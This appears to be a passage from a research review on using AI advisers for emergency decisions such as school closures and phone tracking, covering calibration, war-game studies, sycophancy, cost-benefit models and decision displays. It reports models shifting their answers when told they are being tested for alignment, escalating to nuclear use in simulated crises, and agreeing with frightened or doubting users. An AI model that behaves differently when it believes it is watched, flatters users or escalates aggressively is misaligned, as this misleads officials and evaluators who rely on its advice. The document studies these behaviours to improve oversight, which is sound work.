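Yamin and colleagues also tested how well models follow a stated ratio of the harm of a missed emergency to the harm of a needless visit. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and inferred the ratio implied by the resulting decisions in the same way.

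GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely across most of this range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their answers in response to the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A health director who entered a ratio of 100 might then get advice that reflected a considerably smaller one, with no sign of the difference in the answer.

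Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, though they ranked patients well. Emergencies they rated at, say, 30% did not occur 30% of the time. Suppose an adviser says 24% for outbreaks that turn out severe 8% of the time. If the city tells it to recommend closing schools when its estimate reaches 8%, it will do so when the true chance is only about 3%. Asking the adviser how sure it is probably won't expose the error. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

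A hospital can correct for this by having its doctors review a sample of past cases, then choosing the cutoff in the model's stated probabilities that gives the balance of mistakes the doctors want. This works even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the model ranks the cases correctly.

### From triage to a public emergency

A city could apply the same four steps to its own adviser before any emergency. Staff would write a few hundred descriptions of outbreaks, ask the adviser how likely each one is to be severe, and separately ask it whether to close the schools. In the invented city, the 8% threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 11.5, and the 2% threshold, which leaves out costs to liberty and long-run costs, corresponds to a ratio of 49. If the adviser recommended closure once the chance of a severe outbreak reached about 2%, officials would know that it was behaving as if those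 costs didn't exist.

The method recovers only the ratio between the weight an adviser gives to the costs of closing schools and the weight it gives to the harm of an epidemic. Staff therefore couldn't distinguish an adviser that ignores lost schooling from one that counts it but gives unusually great weight to the harm of an epidemic. To separate the two, they could change one detail at a time, for example by making the closure last three months instead of one. If the adviser's threshold for recommending closure didn't move, its advice gave no weight to the length of the closure.

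The correction for bad probabilities doesn't carry over from triage to outbreaks, because no city has records of several hundred past outbreaks with known outcomes. Triage also involves only two options. A needless hospital trip mainly burdens the patient who asked for advice, while phone tracking burdens people who never consulted anyone. The city would still have to remove forbidden options first, whatever ratio it states.

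### What moves a model's decision about war

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, the political scientist Chupilkin (2026) told 20 recent models that they led a country and asked how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war. The prompts included forecasts that rated five things as low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. He ran all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated everything with an opening sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

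The table shows how far the answer moved, in standard deviations, when each factor changed from low to high.

| Factor | Without the test sentence | With the test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian deaths | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Support at home | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military deaths | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Economic cost had the least influence in both versions. It was the closest item on the list to a long-run cost, and no item covered costs to liberty. The ratings were only "low" and "high", so the result can't show how a model would respond to a specific sum or number of deaths.

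The extra sentence lowered the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in every model. The weight on civilian deaths barely changed, so the lower average doesn't show that the models had become more humane. The models scored lower mainly because they gave less weight to success and public support. They also gave less weight to the military and economic costs of war.

Chupilkin's finding is a reason for caution about all tests of this kind, including those of Samway and colleagues. A question about whether a restriction is "acceptable" sounds like an ethics exam. An official is more likely to ask for a draft of the order, and the model may weigh the considerations differently when writing it. A city should therefore test its adviser with requests its staff would type, without mentioning a test.

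### Whether models escalate more than people

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the first large test of language models in war games, models played against each other. All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

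Payne, of King's College London, then ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even when losing. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne had no human players, so the games can't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. The rules also gave each move a small chance of accidentally becoming more aggressive.

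League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. In their game, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute set their own aims and described their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. When the designers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goal or the models' training causes escalation. Panda and Reddie blame the training texts, which they think contain far more about coercion than about calming a crisis.

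Both explanations may be partly right, but officials can do something only about the effect of goals. An official who tells a model to "stamp out the infection in this city" gives it a goal like the one that League and Dawson gave, while one who asks "What are our options, and what are the drawbacks of each?" does not.

Knowing when a game will end can also change how models play. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games between models that could arm or attack. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, in 42.5% of those in which the players could talk to each other, and in all of those in which the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. This last result is less relevant to epidemics, because a known last round removes any reason to keep an opponent's trust, which is not a consideration with a virus.

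*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of models with people. Groups of students at American universities had played four crisis exercises, choosing from a fixed menu of actions for each country or organisation. Six models received the same briefings and menus. In the first round, a model chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, this fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choices from menus of three to six options would give.

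People and models both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students were in the middle of the range. So these models did not escalate consistently more than people did. The comparison is weak, though, because a second group of students might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. The students also discussed the results of the first round before playing the second, whereas a model given the published prompt plays both rounds in a single answer.

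One of the four exercises simulated an American wildfire, with roles for the federal disaster agency, the Red Cross and a power company. It lasted one round and produced the closest agreement between models and students. This is mildly reassuring for civil emergencies, though agreement with students does not show that the models were right. Across all the exercises, democratic values and rights were the main argument in fewer than 10% of the models' explanations. Diplomatic crises offer few occasions to mention them, but this result gives officials no reason to expect a model to raise civil liberties unprompted.

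The newest and largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and gave each one to eight models five times. In a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in under 2%. The models were much less aggressive than in Payne's games, probably because each question stood alone and they had no opponent to beat. The study collected no human answers for comparison.

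All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. An official who asks once sees only one of these answers. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating every question several times when testing a model, and city officials would benefit from doing the same when they ask for advice. If a model recommends closing the schools in three runs out of five, the officials learn that the case is close, which a single answer would have hidden.

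Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that simulations like these are useful for finding faults but can't establish that a model is safe to use in a crisis. That seems right, because a model that launches missiles in a game has shown a weakness, but one that behaves well there might still give bad advice in a real crisis.

### When the user is frightened

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In crisis advice, the most important kind is accepting the user's framing of a problem. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) explains that this prevents users from correcting their own flawed assumptions. For example, a health director who asks how to enforce phone tracking has already assumed that the city should track phones.

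The closest experiment to a frightened official seeking advice tested personal decisions. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) gave six commercial models descriptions of people about to make a rash decision on weak evidence. In one, an office worker who earns $75 a month from writing and has about 500 followers plans to quit and write full time. The researchers added or removed emotional language while keeping the facts the same. Emotional language made five of the six models, including some of the most expensive, more likely to endorse the decision. Claude Opus showed no significant change. The people were invented and their decisions mainly affected themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an official deciding for a city. The result is still a concern, because the models became more supportive when the user most needed a second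 opinion.

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of alarming language by adding sentences to the crisis scenarios stating that the country's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. Nuclear choices rose significantly in three of the eight models, by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points, and did not change significantly in the other five. By comparison, changing the country that the model was advising from the United States to North Korea increased the average rate of nuclear choices from 10% to 31%. Alarming words therefore seem to have less effect than the facts of the case, at least in multiple-choice questions. A user who pleads for reassurance in a conversation may have more effect than alarming words in a document.

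A user's doubt can sway a model, as fear can. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. A mayor who dislikes advice to close the schools might get different advice just by questioning it. The same paper cites evidence that how much models agree with a user depends heavily on whether the user states a view or asks about it. This makes sycophancy hard to measure, but it also suggests that officials could guard against it by wording their requests carefully.

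A better prompt may also help. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing in 50% of the personal disputes tested when it reasoned in the usual way, and in none when it followed more structured reasoning steps. The test covered one model and ten prompts, so the evidence is only suggestive.

None of these studies tested frightened officials using a model during an emergency. If the effect carries over, it would push officials further in the direction they already leaned. The health director, coming from a full ward, might write that children will die unless the schools close tonight, while the mayor might write that closing them would ruin families over a handful of cases. The same model could agree with both on the same forecast, and each could arrive at the meeting believing that an independent source had backed them. To check for this, the city can have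 someone with no stake in the answer ask the model one neutral question that includes the agreed cost ratio, and show everyone the reply.

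## Displays that set costs beside benefits, and how they performed

A neutral question protects officials from a model that agrees with everyone, but the reply can still omit costs that nobody asked about or built in. *The role of economic evaluation in modelling public health and social measures*, a systematic review, found that modellers of Covid-19 restrictions usually simulated the health effects, while any estimates of the social costs came from separate work. Several groups have since tried to show both together. They have made progress with financial and schooling costs, but much less with costs to liberty.

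### Joining an epidemic to an economy

DAEDALUS, a computer model from the Jameel Institute at Imperial College London, simulates an epidemic and an economy together. According to its technical description, the model divides a country's people into four age groups and its workers into 45 sectors. Infection spreads in the community, in workplaces, and between customers and staff. When a government closes a sector, the model reduces the contacts there and the sector's output. Sectors that stay open also lose output, because some of their workers are ill or dead.

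The model then converts everything into money and adds it up:

total loss = value of life-years lost + lost output + lost education.

The education term is the number of pupils times the value of a school day, minus whatever remote teaching makes up. The value of a day is based on the assumption that each extra year of schooling raises later earnings by 8%. The total therefore includes a long-run cost from the first day of a closure, which the British Treasury's advice in 2020 never did.

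Anyone can try the model through DAEDALUS Explore, a public dashboard that covers seven types of pandemic in 67 countries, according to Imperial College London's *National responses informed by economics and behaviour*. The model should help answer questions such as how many people a country must vaccinate before it can reopen schools without many more deaths, according to Community Jameel's *Jameel Institute at Imperial presents latest DAEDALUS research modelling effects*.

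Adding the losses together can hide the smaller ones. In a worked example for Canada with a disease like the 1918 influenza, the Jameel Institute's software gives a total loss of about $739 billion. Lost life-years account for 97% of that total, and lost education for less than 0.2%, or about $1.2 billion. The software can list the three kinds of loss separately, and a display for officials should always do so.

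The choice of what to count can reverse the advice. *Competing societal objectives in epidemic mitigation* (Johnson, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) added poverty to the DAEDALUS model and applied it to the first six months of Covid-19 in the Philippines. For each of six goals, the model searched for the best pattern of closures that kept hospitals within capacity. The table shows four of these goals.

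| Goal of the plan | Teaching lost (months) | Output lost | Life-years lost | Extra poverty (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most output | 2.52 | 11.5% | 239,000 | 28.4 million |
| Least poverty | 2.52 | 14.0% | 237,000 | 20.6 million |
| Output, lives and schooling | 0 | 14.5% | 219,000 | 46.1 million |
| The same, with a high weight on poverty | 0.14 | 14.6% | 228,000 | 28.8 million |

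In each version, the best plan put the burden on whoever the goal left out. When the goal left out schooling, the plan closed every school for the whole period. Pupils lost 2.52 months of schooling rather than four because the model treats remote teaching as 37% as good as a classroom. When the goal included schooling, the plan kept every school open but pushed far more people into poverty, because it closed more of the businesses that employ them. Giving poverty a high weight undid most of that increase, but lost 9,000 more life-years and a few days of lessons.

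Johnson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the model. It assumed a single rate of transmission, and they call optimisation "incompatible with uncertainty". They had to borrow workplace contact rates from a French study, and their results did not correspond well to what happened. Haw, who led the first DAEDALUS paper, also lists the model's high sensitivity to some contact rates as a limitation. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Pandemics in Low-, Middle- and High-Income Countries*, which used the same kind of model, estimated average losses from 1.9% to 439.5% of a year's national income, depending on the disease and the country. Strict closures were more likely to be the best plan when the disease was severe or when the researchers put a higher value on a year of life. Officials can use such a model to learn which assumptions affect the choice of plan, but they should not treat its best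 plan as an instruction.

The formula has no term for liberty. It counts the output lost when a café closes, but a night-time curfew in a city whose cafés have already closed adds almost no cost. Compulsory phone tracking would look even better, since it could reduce infections without closing any business. In a similar model, from *Disease-economy trade-offs under alternative epidemic control strategies*, isolating infected people costs the economy less than a blanket lockdown. Isolation is also milder for most people, but the authorities have to find the infected people first. If they do it through phone records, some of the economic saving depends on a loss of privacy that the model cannot show.

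### The Pandemic Response Challenge and its measure of cost

The Pandemic Response Challenge tried to count restrictions themselves as a cost. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize contests, launched it with the technology company Cognizant in late 2020, offered $500,000 in prizes, and announced the winners in March 2021. Teams first wrote programs that predicted cases from the restrictions in force. In the final round, their programs proposed plans for countries and regions, combining twelve kinds of measure such as school closures, limits on gatherings, testing and masks. The organisers could not try the plans on real countries, so they used a prediction model to estimate the resulting cases.

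Each program could propose several plans for the same place, from light to strict. When the plans are plotted by cases and cost, those that no other plan beats on both measures form a *trade-off curve*. A curve has an advantage over a single recommendation because it shows officials how many more cases they would have to accept for lighter restrictions and leaves the choice to them.

The weak point was the cost axis, which measured a plan's strictness as a weighted sum of the levels of its measures. The organisers supplied the weights as an input, so a government could in principle have entered its own judgement of how much worse a stay-at-home order is than a mask rule. But the levels came from a database of governments' Covid-19 policies kept by Oxford researchers, and its categories record little of what makes a restriction burdensome.

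The Oxford database's summary score, the *stringency index*, shows the problem. Hale and colleagues (2021) average nine indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Closing every school adds about 11 points, and so does a coordinated public information campaign. The index leaves out contact tracing, so the invented city's phone tracking would add nothing. The Challenge did include contact tracing, but it measured only how comprehensive the tracing was, so nurses telephoning every patient's contacts would have scored the same as tracking every resident's phone.

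A score for one day also doesn't show whether an order lapses on Friday or has no end date, or whether the police enforce it evenly or mainly in poorer districts. Hale and colleagues warn against reading the index as a measure of whether a response was appropriate or effective. The index suits their purpose of comparing policies across countries and over time, but it is a poor measure of lost liberty.

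### What Dutch citizens chose to reopen

In spring 2020 about 30,000 people in the Netherlands advised on how to relax the lockdown. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) describe the method, *participatory value evaluation*, which presents citizens with a government's problem and its constraints. Participants saw eight options, such as allowing visits to nursing homes or reopening hairdressers and other contact professions. Each came with estimates of its effects on deaths, lasting illness, household incomes and pressure on hospitals. Participants could choose any combination that kept hospital pressure within a limit.

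Participants had to make trade-offs to stay within the limit, so the researchers could infer how they weighed the effects. On average, participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. They wanted some restrictions relaxed, but not so much that hospitals would be badly overloaded, and many supported reopening the contact professions first.

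The list of effects did not include freedom, but the options were themselves freedoms. A participant could choose nursing home visits simply because families should be able to see each other, and could explain this in writing. Participants also disliked options that would have lifted restrictions for only some people, such as those with immunity or those living in the northern provinces, because they wanted decisions that would unite the country. A stringency score would count such a partial relaxation as progress and would not reflect this objection.

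Most participants had volunteered, so they may have cared more about the subject than their neighbours. A city couldn't organise such a consultation while infections double every three days, but it could hold one before any emergency and use the results to set openly how an AI adviser weighs costs against benefits, instead of relying on the model's implicit weighting.

### Helping officials respond to the size of an effect

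Officials may respond weakly to figures even when they have them all. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this with 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, most of them fairly senior. Each read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes, which stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. Participants then picked the highest cost at which they would fund each programme.

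They valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. This is an elasticity of 0.33, where 1 would mean that value rose in proportion to impact.

Two changes in format raised the elasticity. When participants saw two versions of a programme side by side, it rose by 0.26, so that ten times the impact was worth nearly four times as much to them. When they saw the yearly cost per person helped, which they could have calculated from figures they already had, it rose by 0.20. A sample of 500 members of the American public started lower, at 0.21. The two changes raised their elasticity by 0.21 on average, and using both together roughly doubled the effect.

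The officials responded much more strongly to how long effects lasted than to how many people a programme reached. Ten times the duration nearly quadrupled the value they placed on a programme, while ten times as many people raised it by only about 70%. Toma and Bell suggest that days, months and years are easier to grasp. If this also applies to harms, "for a month" will affect an official more than "400,000 residents", so a display needs to give both.

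This is the best evidence on formats from real policymakers, but only 13% of those invited took part, and the conditions differed from those of a crisis meeting. The programmes were imaginary and beneficial, and nobody was in a hurry. The two programmes on the same page were versions of one another, which made them far easier to compare than a school closure and a phone-tracking order. An elasticity of 1 is not necessarily correct, since an official may have good reasons to value a small programme. The aids also made participants more certain of their answers, which would be a drawback if the figures on the page were wrong.

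### Advice that leaves room for judgement

Seeing the costs does not help officials who simply follow the AI's advice. One remedy is to have them form a judgment before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

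Committing first can also make people less likely to accept good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not slow them down. In the invented city, a mayor who has written "keep the schools open" may therefore stick to that decision after a correct warning. A private note that the mayor can revise without embarrassment seems safer than a public statement.

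Another approach is to have a machine argue against the favoured option. In experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2024), groups made decisions with an AI's recommendation while a language model acted as devil's advocate. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI appropriately, usually without adding much to their workload. In the city, the adviser should argue against the favoured option whether it comes from the health director or the AI. A good argument could lead officials to choose a bad alternative, particularly late in a meeting about a fast outbreak, so the adviser should make its case once and briefly.

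A warning takes less work to provide than either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted invented tissue samples into healthy and diseased. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind that people could easily classify on their own.

| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors on the misleading samples |
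|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | None | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults) | General warning | about 17% |
| | None | about 30% |
| 3 (243 adults) | General warning | 32% |
| | None | 35% |
| | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning helps, especially one that gives the error rate. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people working alone. Most participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate quite accurately, but people who know that an AI is wrong one time in six still can't tell from that which advice is wrong. The warning did seem to help after the AI was switched off, because warned participants repeated its mistakes less often.

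Explaining the advice is a popular remedy with doubtful results. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers had set the AI to be right only half the time. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good.

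Half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. They found the AI more transparent, and people who found it more transparent followed more of both its right and its wrong advice. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI, and the direct link between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was weak. The danger is therefore plausible rather than proven. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that a language model's explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

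An adviser can also point to a problem without solving it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play full games. At critical moments, players in some games got a signal that the position deserved attention, in others they saw the best move, and in the rest they got no help. Seeing the best move gave the best result at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. The signal helped less at first but also improved later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none over the whole game.

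Officials make a series of decisions in an emergency. If they accept a recommendation to close the schools, they must later decide when to reopen them. This favours attention signals such as "nobody has set an end date for the tracking". But strong players gained over 70% as much from attention signals as from revealed moves, while weaker players gained less, and city officials facing a new disease are closer to weak players. Poulidis and colleagues also recommend direct advice when speed matters more than reflection, so a warning that the hospitals will be full by Thursday should come with a proposed action.

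### Showing a range

A single figure doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is, but officials may fear that a range will look weak. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how expressing uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

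Ranges can also improve decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people play the manager of a road maintenance company, who decided each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Those who saw the uncertainty in the forecast salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions when it was given without the uncertainty. The players dealt with a familiar hazard over many rounds, whereas a city may face a new disease only once.

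### One screen for the invented city

The city's health director, mayor and lawyer still have to decide about schools and phone tracking. Suppose the city has 70,000 pupils, phone tracking would cover 400,000 residents, and experts put the chance of a severe outbreak between 10% and 40%. Testing will continue whatever the officials decide, and the officials will meet again in a week. The AI adviser shows them this range of probabilities and the table below before recommending anything. Every figure is invented.

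| | Change nothing for a week | Close only schools with cases; offer a voluntary tracing app | Close all schools for a month | Close all schools and track all phones for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the outbreak is severe, out of 1,000 units | Delay adds 100 to 400 units that no later measure can prevent | 400 to 600 | 700 to 900 | Up to 100 more than closing schools alone |
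| Freedom lost | None by order | 6,000 pupils kept from school for two weeks | 70,000 pupils kept from school for a month | The same, and the city can see where 400,000 people go for a month |
| Harm that appears later | Untreated illness if hospitals fill | Two weeks of lessons for 6,000 pupils | A month of lessons for every pupil | The same, and other agencies may keep copies of the records |
| Who bears most of it | Older and sick residents | Families near the first cases | Poorer pupils; parents who can't work from home | The same, and districts with the most police checks |
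| Ends | Day 7 | Day 14 at each school | Day 30, unless the council votes to renew | Day 30; city deletes the records by day 60 |
| Worth choosing over the option to its left if a severe outbreak is more likely than | | About 3% | About 12% | At least 30% |

The last row comes from the formula for the action threshold. Over a month, closing all schools costs 50 units and the milder option costs 15. Closing all schools therefore costs 35 units more, and it prevents a further 300 units of harm in a severe outbreak. Dividing 35 by 300 gives about 12%. Adding tracking costs another 30 units and prevents at most another 100 units of harm.

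Below the table, the adviser would state what could change the advice. If tests showed that children rarely pass on the infection, closing all schools would prevent much less and the milder option would look better. If wards filled faster than forecast, the chance of a severe outbreak would rise, and so would the harm from waiting. Even then, the lawyer could call tracking necessary only if it would prevent clearly more than the voluntary app does.

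Each official would write down a preferred option before seeing the recommendation. The AI adviser would then give its recommendation and a short argument against the option most officials prefer. It would also state that it has no record of accuracy on this disease, because a reassuring accuracy figure from influenza would mislead them.

Some of these features have better support than others.

| Feature of the screen | Closest evidence | What nobody has shown |
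|---|---|---|
| Options side by side | Toma and Bell's trial with officials | That it helps with measures as different as schools and phones |
| Numbers affected and duration | The same trial, in which duration had the larger effect | That it works for harms |
| Liberty costs in words | Survey participants who read about infringements in China and South Korea became less willing to give up rights | That officials would choose differently |
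| Long-run costs | Reminders of other uses for money, the remedy for opportunity cost neglect | That it works for harms that are years away |
| Ranges | The experiments on salting roads and on trust | That it helps with an unfamiliar threat |
| A first view before the advice | The experiments with meals and X-rays | That it helps committees |
| A case against the favoured option | The devil's advocate experiments | That it helps officials under time pressure |
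| A milder option, who bears the cost, the end date, and what would change the advice | None | Whether officials notice or use them |

The features in the last row are untested, but there are other reasons to include them. The law requires officials to consider milder options, and Waldron's objection about fairness is a reason to show who bears the cost. An end date belongs in the display because some powers without one have outlasted their cause. A trial could still find that nobody reads this information.

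### Overload, false precision and steering by layout

The table has six rows and four options, and an exhausted health director may not read it all. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people who face more than they can process may accept a model's output without checking it. A crowded display could therefore cause the deference it was meant to prevent. Toma and Bell found that two aids together did better than one, which is some reassurance that more information need not hurt, but their participants had no deadline.

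The city can give officials less to read by limiting the options to four and putting sources and calculations behind a link. If officials have only ten minutes, the rows on harm prevented, freedom lost and end date matter most, because an official who lacks them could sign an order without knowing what it does. Staff should test in a rehearsal whether colleagues can recall those three facts after a minute with the screen. If they can't, the screen should show less.

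Another objection is that "12%" looks like a measurement but depends on somebody's guess that closing the schools costs 50 units. Much of that guess is a value judgement about liberty and lessons. The table keeps the judgement visible by describing the lost freedom in words, with the number of people and days, and by giving the cost in units only in the last row. Officials should be able to change the 50 and see how the threshold moves. If a lawyer doubled it to 100 and the threshold rose to about 28%, the group would see that their disagreement over the figure matters when the chance is 20% but hardly matters when it is 40%.

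Removing the last row would avoid false precision, but officials would then have to do the division in their heads, which Toma and Bell's participants did badly. Describing the costs to liberty in words also carries a risk, because the harm prevented has a figure in units and people may give more weight to whatever has one. The counts of pupils and residents partly address this risk, and a trial with officials could settle fairly cheaply whether they are enough.

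The hardest objection is that any layout pushes people towards some choice. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" describe the same result, and Vicente and Matute's participants made fewer errors with the first, although the gap was too small to rule out chance. In an experiment on consumer choice, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found that adding an option clearly worse than one of the others made people more likely to choose the better of those two. A supplier who wanted the city to track phones could exploit this by adding a second tracking plan that is more intrusive but prevents no more harm. A rule removing any option that prevents no more harm than a milder one would also remove such decoys.

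No layout can be neutral, because something has to come first and something has to be largest. The city can agree on a layout with the health director and the lawyer before an emergency, and publish it so that people notice any later change. It can also test the layout in a rehearsal by giving half the officials the table with its columns in reverse order and the thresholds recalculated to match. If those officials close the schools much more often than the rest, the order of the columns is influencing a decision that should depend on the outbreak.

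## Tools in use, and the rules that require costs to be recorded

The invented city's screen is only a design. Two studies from 2026 describe what tools are used by, and sold to, emergency managers in the United States, who plan for disasters and coordinate the response. The Markle Foundation, an American charity that wants to spread useful AI among these managers, paid for both studies. Neither study reports a tool that shows officials how a measure burdens the people who live under it, but neither was designed to look for one, so such tools may exist.

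### What emergency managers use, want and distrust

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns talked about their work, and later sessions added researchers and charities. Aspen Digital ran the workshops and chose whom to invite, and the project exists to promote AI, so the participants were probably keener on it than their colleagues elsewhere.

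Most participants who use AI use chatbots for research, notes, summaries, translations and first drafts of plans. One man, the only emergency manager in his area, has a language model do research at night for the plans he works on during the day. A state official uses one to prepare requests for federal disaster aid in hours instead of days. Some participants have no approved tool and use personal accounts, entering only public information because they don't know how the companies store what they enter. An inquiry would struggle to recover advice that an official got through a personal account.

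Participants worried about accuracy, privacy and the loss of human judgement. Several feared that inexperienced staff would not notice a chatbot's mistakes and would base recommendations on them. Few feared for their jobs, because most offices have hardly any staff to replace. More than half of local agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee.

The workshops produced a list of 40 uses for AI. Participants most often wanted forecasts to support decisions and summaries of incoming information, and said they feared misreading the signs and so acting wrongly or failing to act. Several also wanted AI to compare their written plans with the latest reports and alert them when a trigger for action had been met.

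A trigger in a plan works like an action threshold. A tool that detects the trigger sooner will also apply the plan writers' cost ratio sooner, even if they forgot a cost. None of the 40 uses involves estimating what residents would lose in an evacuation or closure. The closest is estimating the return on projects that reduce future damage. Estimates of residents' losses may be missing partly because the workshops asked which functions matter most for saving lives, protecting property and speeding recovery, which gave participants little reason to mention a cost that nobody had reminded them of.

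### What the products offer

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, surveys AI products for emergency management. The researchers searched the web, company databases and conference exhibitor lists between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 1,892 candidates and kept 1,179 products from 717 companies, all with headquarters in the United States. Language models gathered most of the details from public web pages, and a model from another company checked them. Analysts then reviewed a random sample of 240 products and confirmed at least 90% of the entries for each feature.

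That makes the study a fairly reliable account of what companies advertise. For evidence of use, the RAND team relied on a 2025 survey in which 23% of local emergency offices and 58% of state offices had some access to AI. Both figures have probably risen since.

About half of the products are documented as having been designed for emergencies or used in one. The rest are general tools that might help. Just over half of all the products support disaster response and only 12% support preparation, though an office has to do most of the work of estimating costs before a disaster starts.

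Only 37 products help officials decide on protective action, such as evacuating people or telling them to stay indoors. The main kinds manage evacuation zones, simulate the spread of a fire, or turn a flood forecast into recommended actions. RAND's descriptions of these tools cover the hazard and the timing of an order, but not the harm the order might do. An official who relied on one of them could repeat the mistake made at Fukushima, where a single evacuation zone covered both healthy families and frail patients. But the researchers did not classify products by whether they estimate the costs of a measure, so some of the 37 may do so.

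The tools themselves can also reduce people's privacy. Jensen and colleagues found that 94% of the products handle sensitive data, most often people's locations. They counted any product that used such data, however well the company protected it, so the figure shows how many products need a privacy check, not how many are dangerous. Fewer than 1% of the products came with a claim to follow either of the two main AI governance standards.

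A city's AI adviser may be unavailable in a disaster, because 78% of the products stop working without a continuous internet connection and only 10% work fully offline. If the agreed thresholds and cost estimates are stored only in the tool, officials lose access to them when the network fails. A printed copy would solve that problem.

### The European verdict, a year on

SAPEA's December 2025 review concluded that AI excels at standardised tasks with a lot of data, such as monitoring the environment, giving early warning and assessing damage from satellite images. It judged AI not yet well suited to new situations, to cases without suitable training data, or to decisions that involve moral choices or trade-offs. An outbreak of an unfamiliar disease involves all three.

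Eight experts wrote the review in under six months, about half the usual time, using a targeted selection of academic and other literature. They chose not to compare products because a comparison would soon be out of date. They warned that a system can forecast floods well in one river basin and fail in the next. Their verdict is therefore a careful expert judgement about AI in general, not the result of a test.

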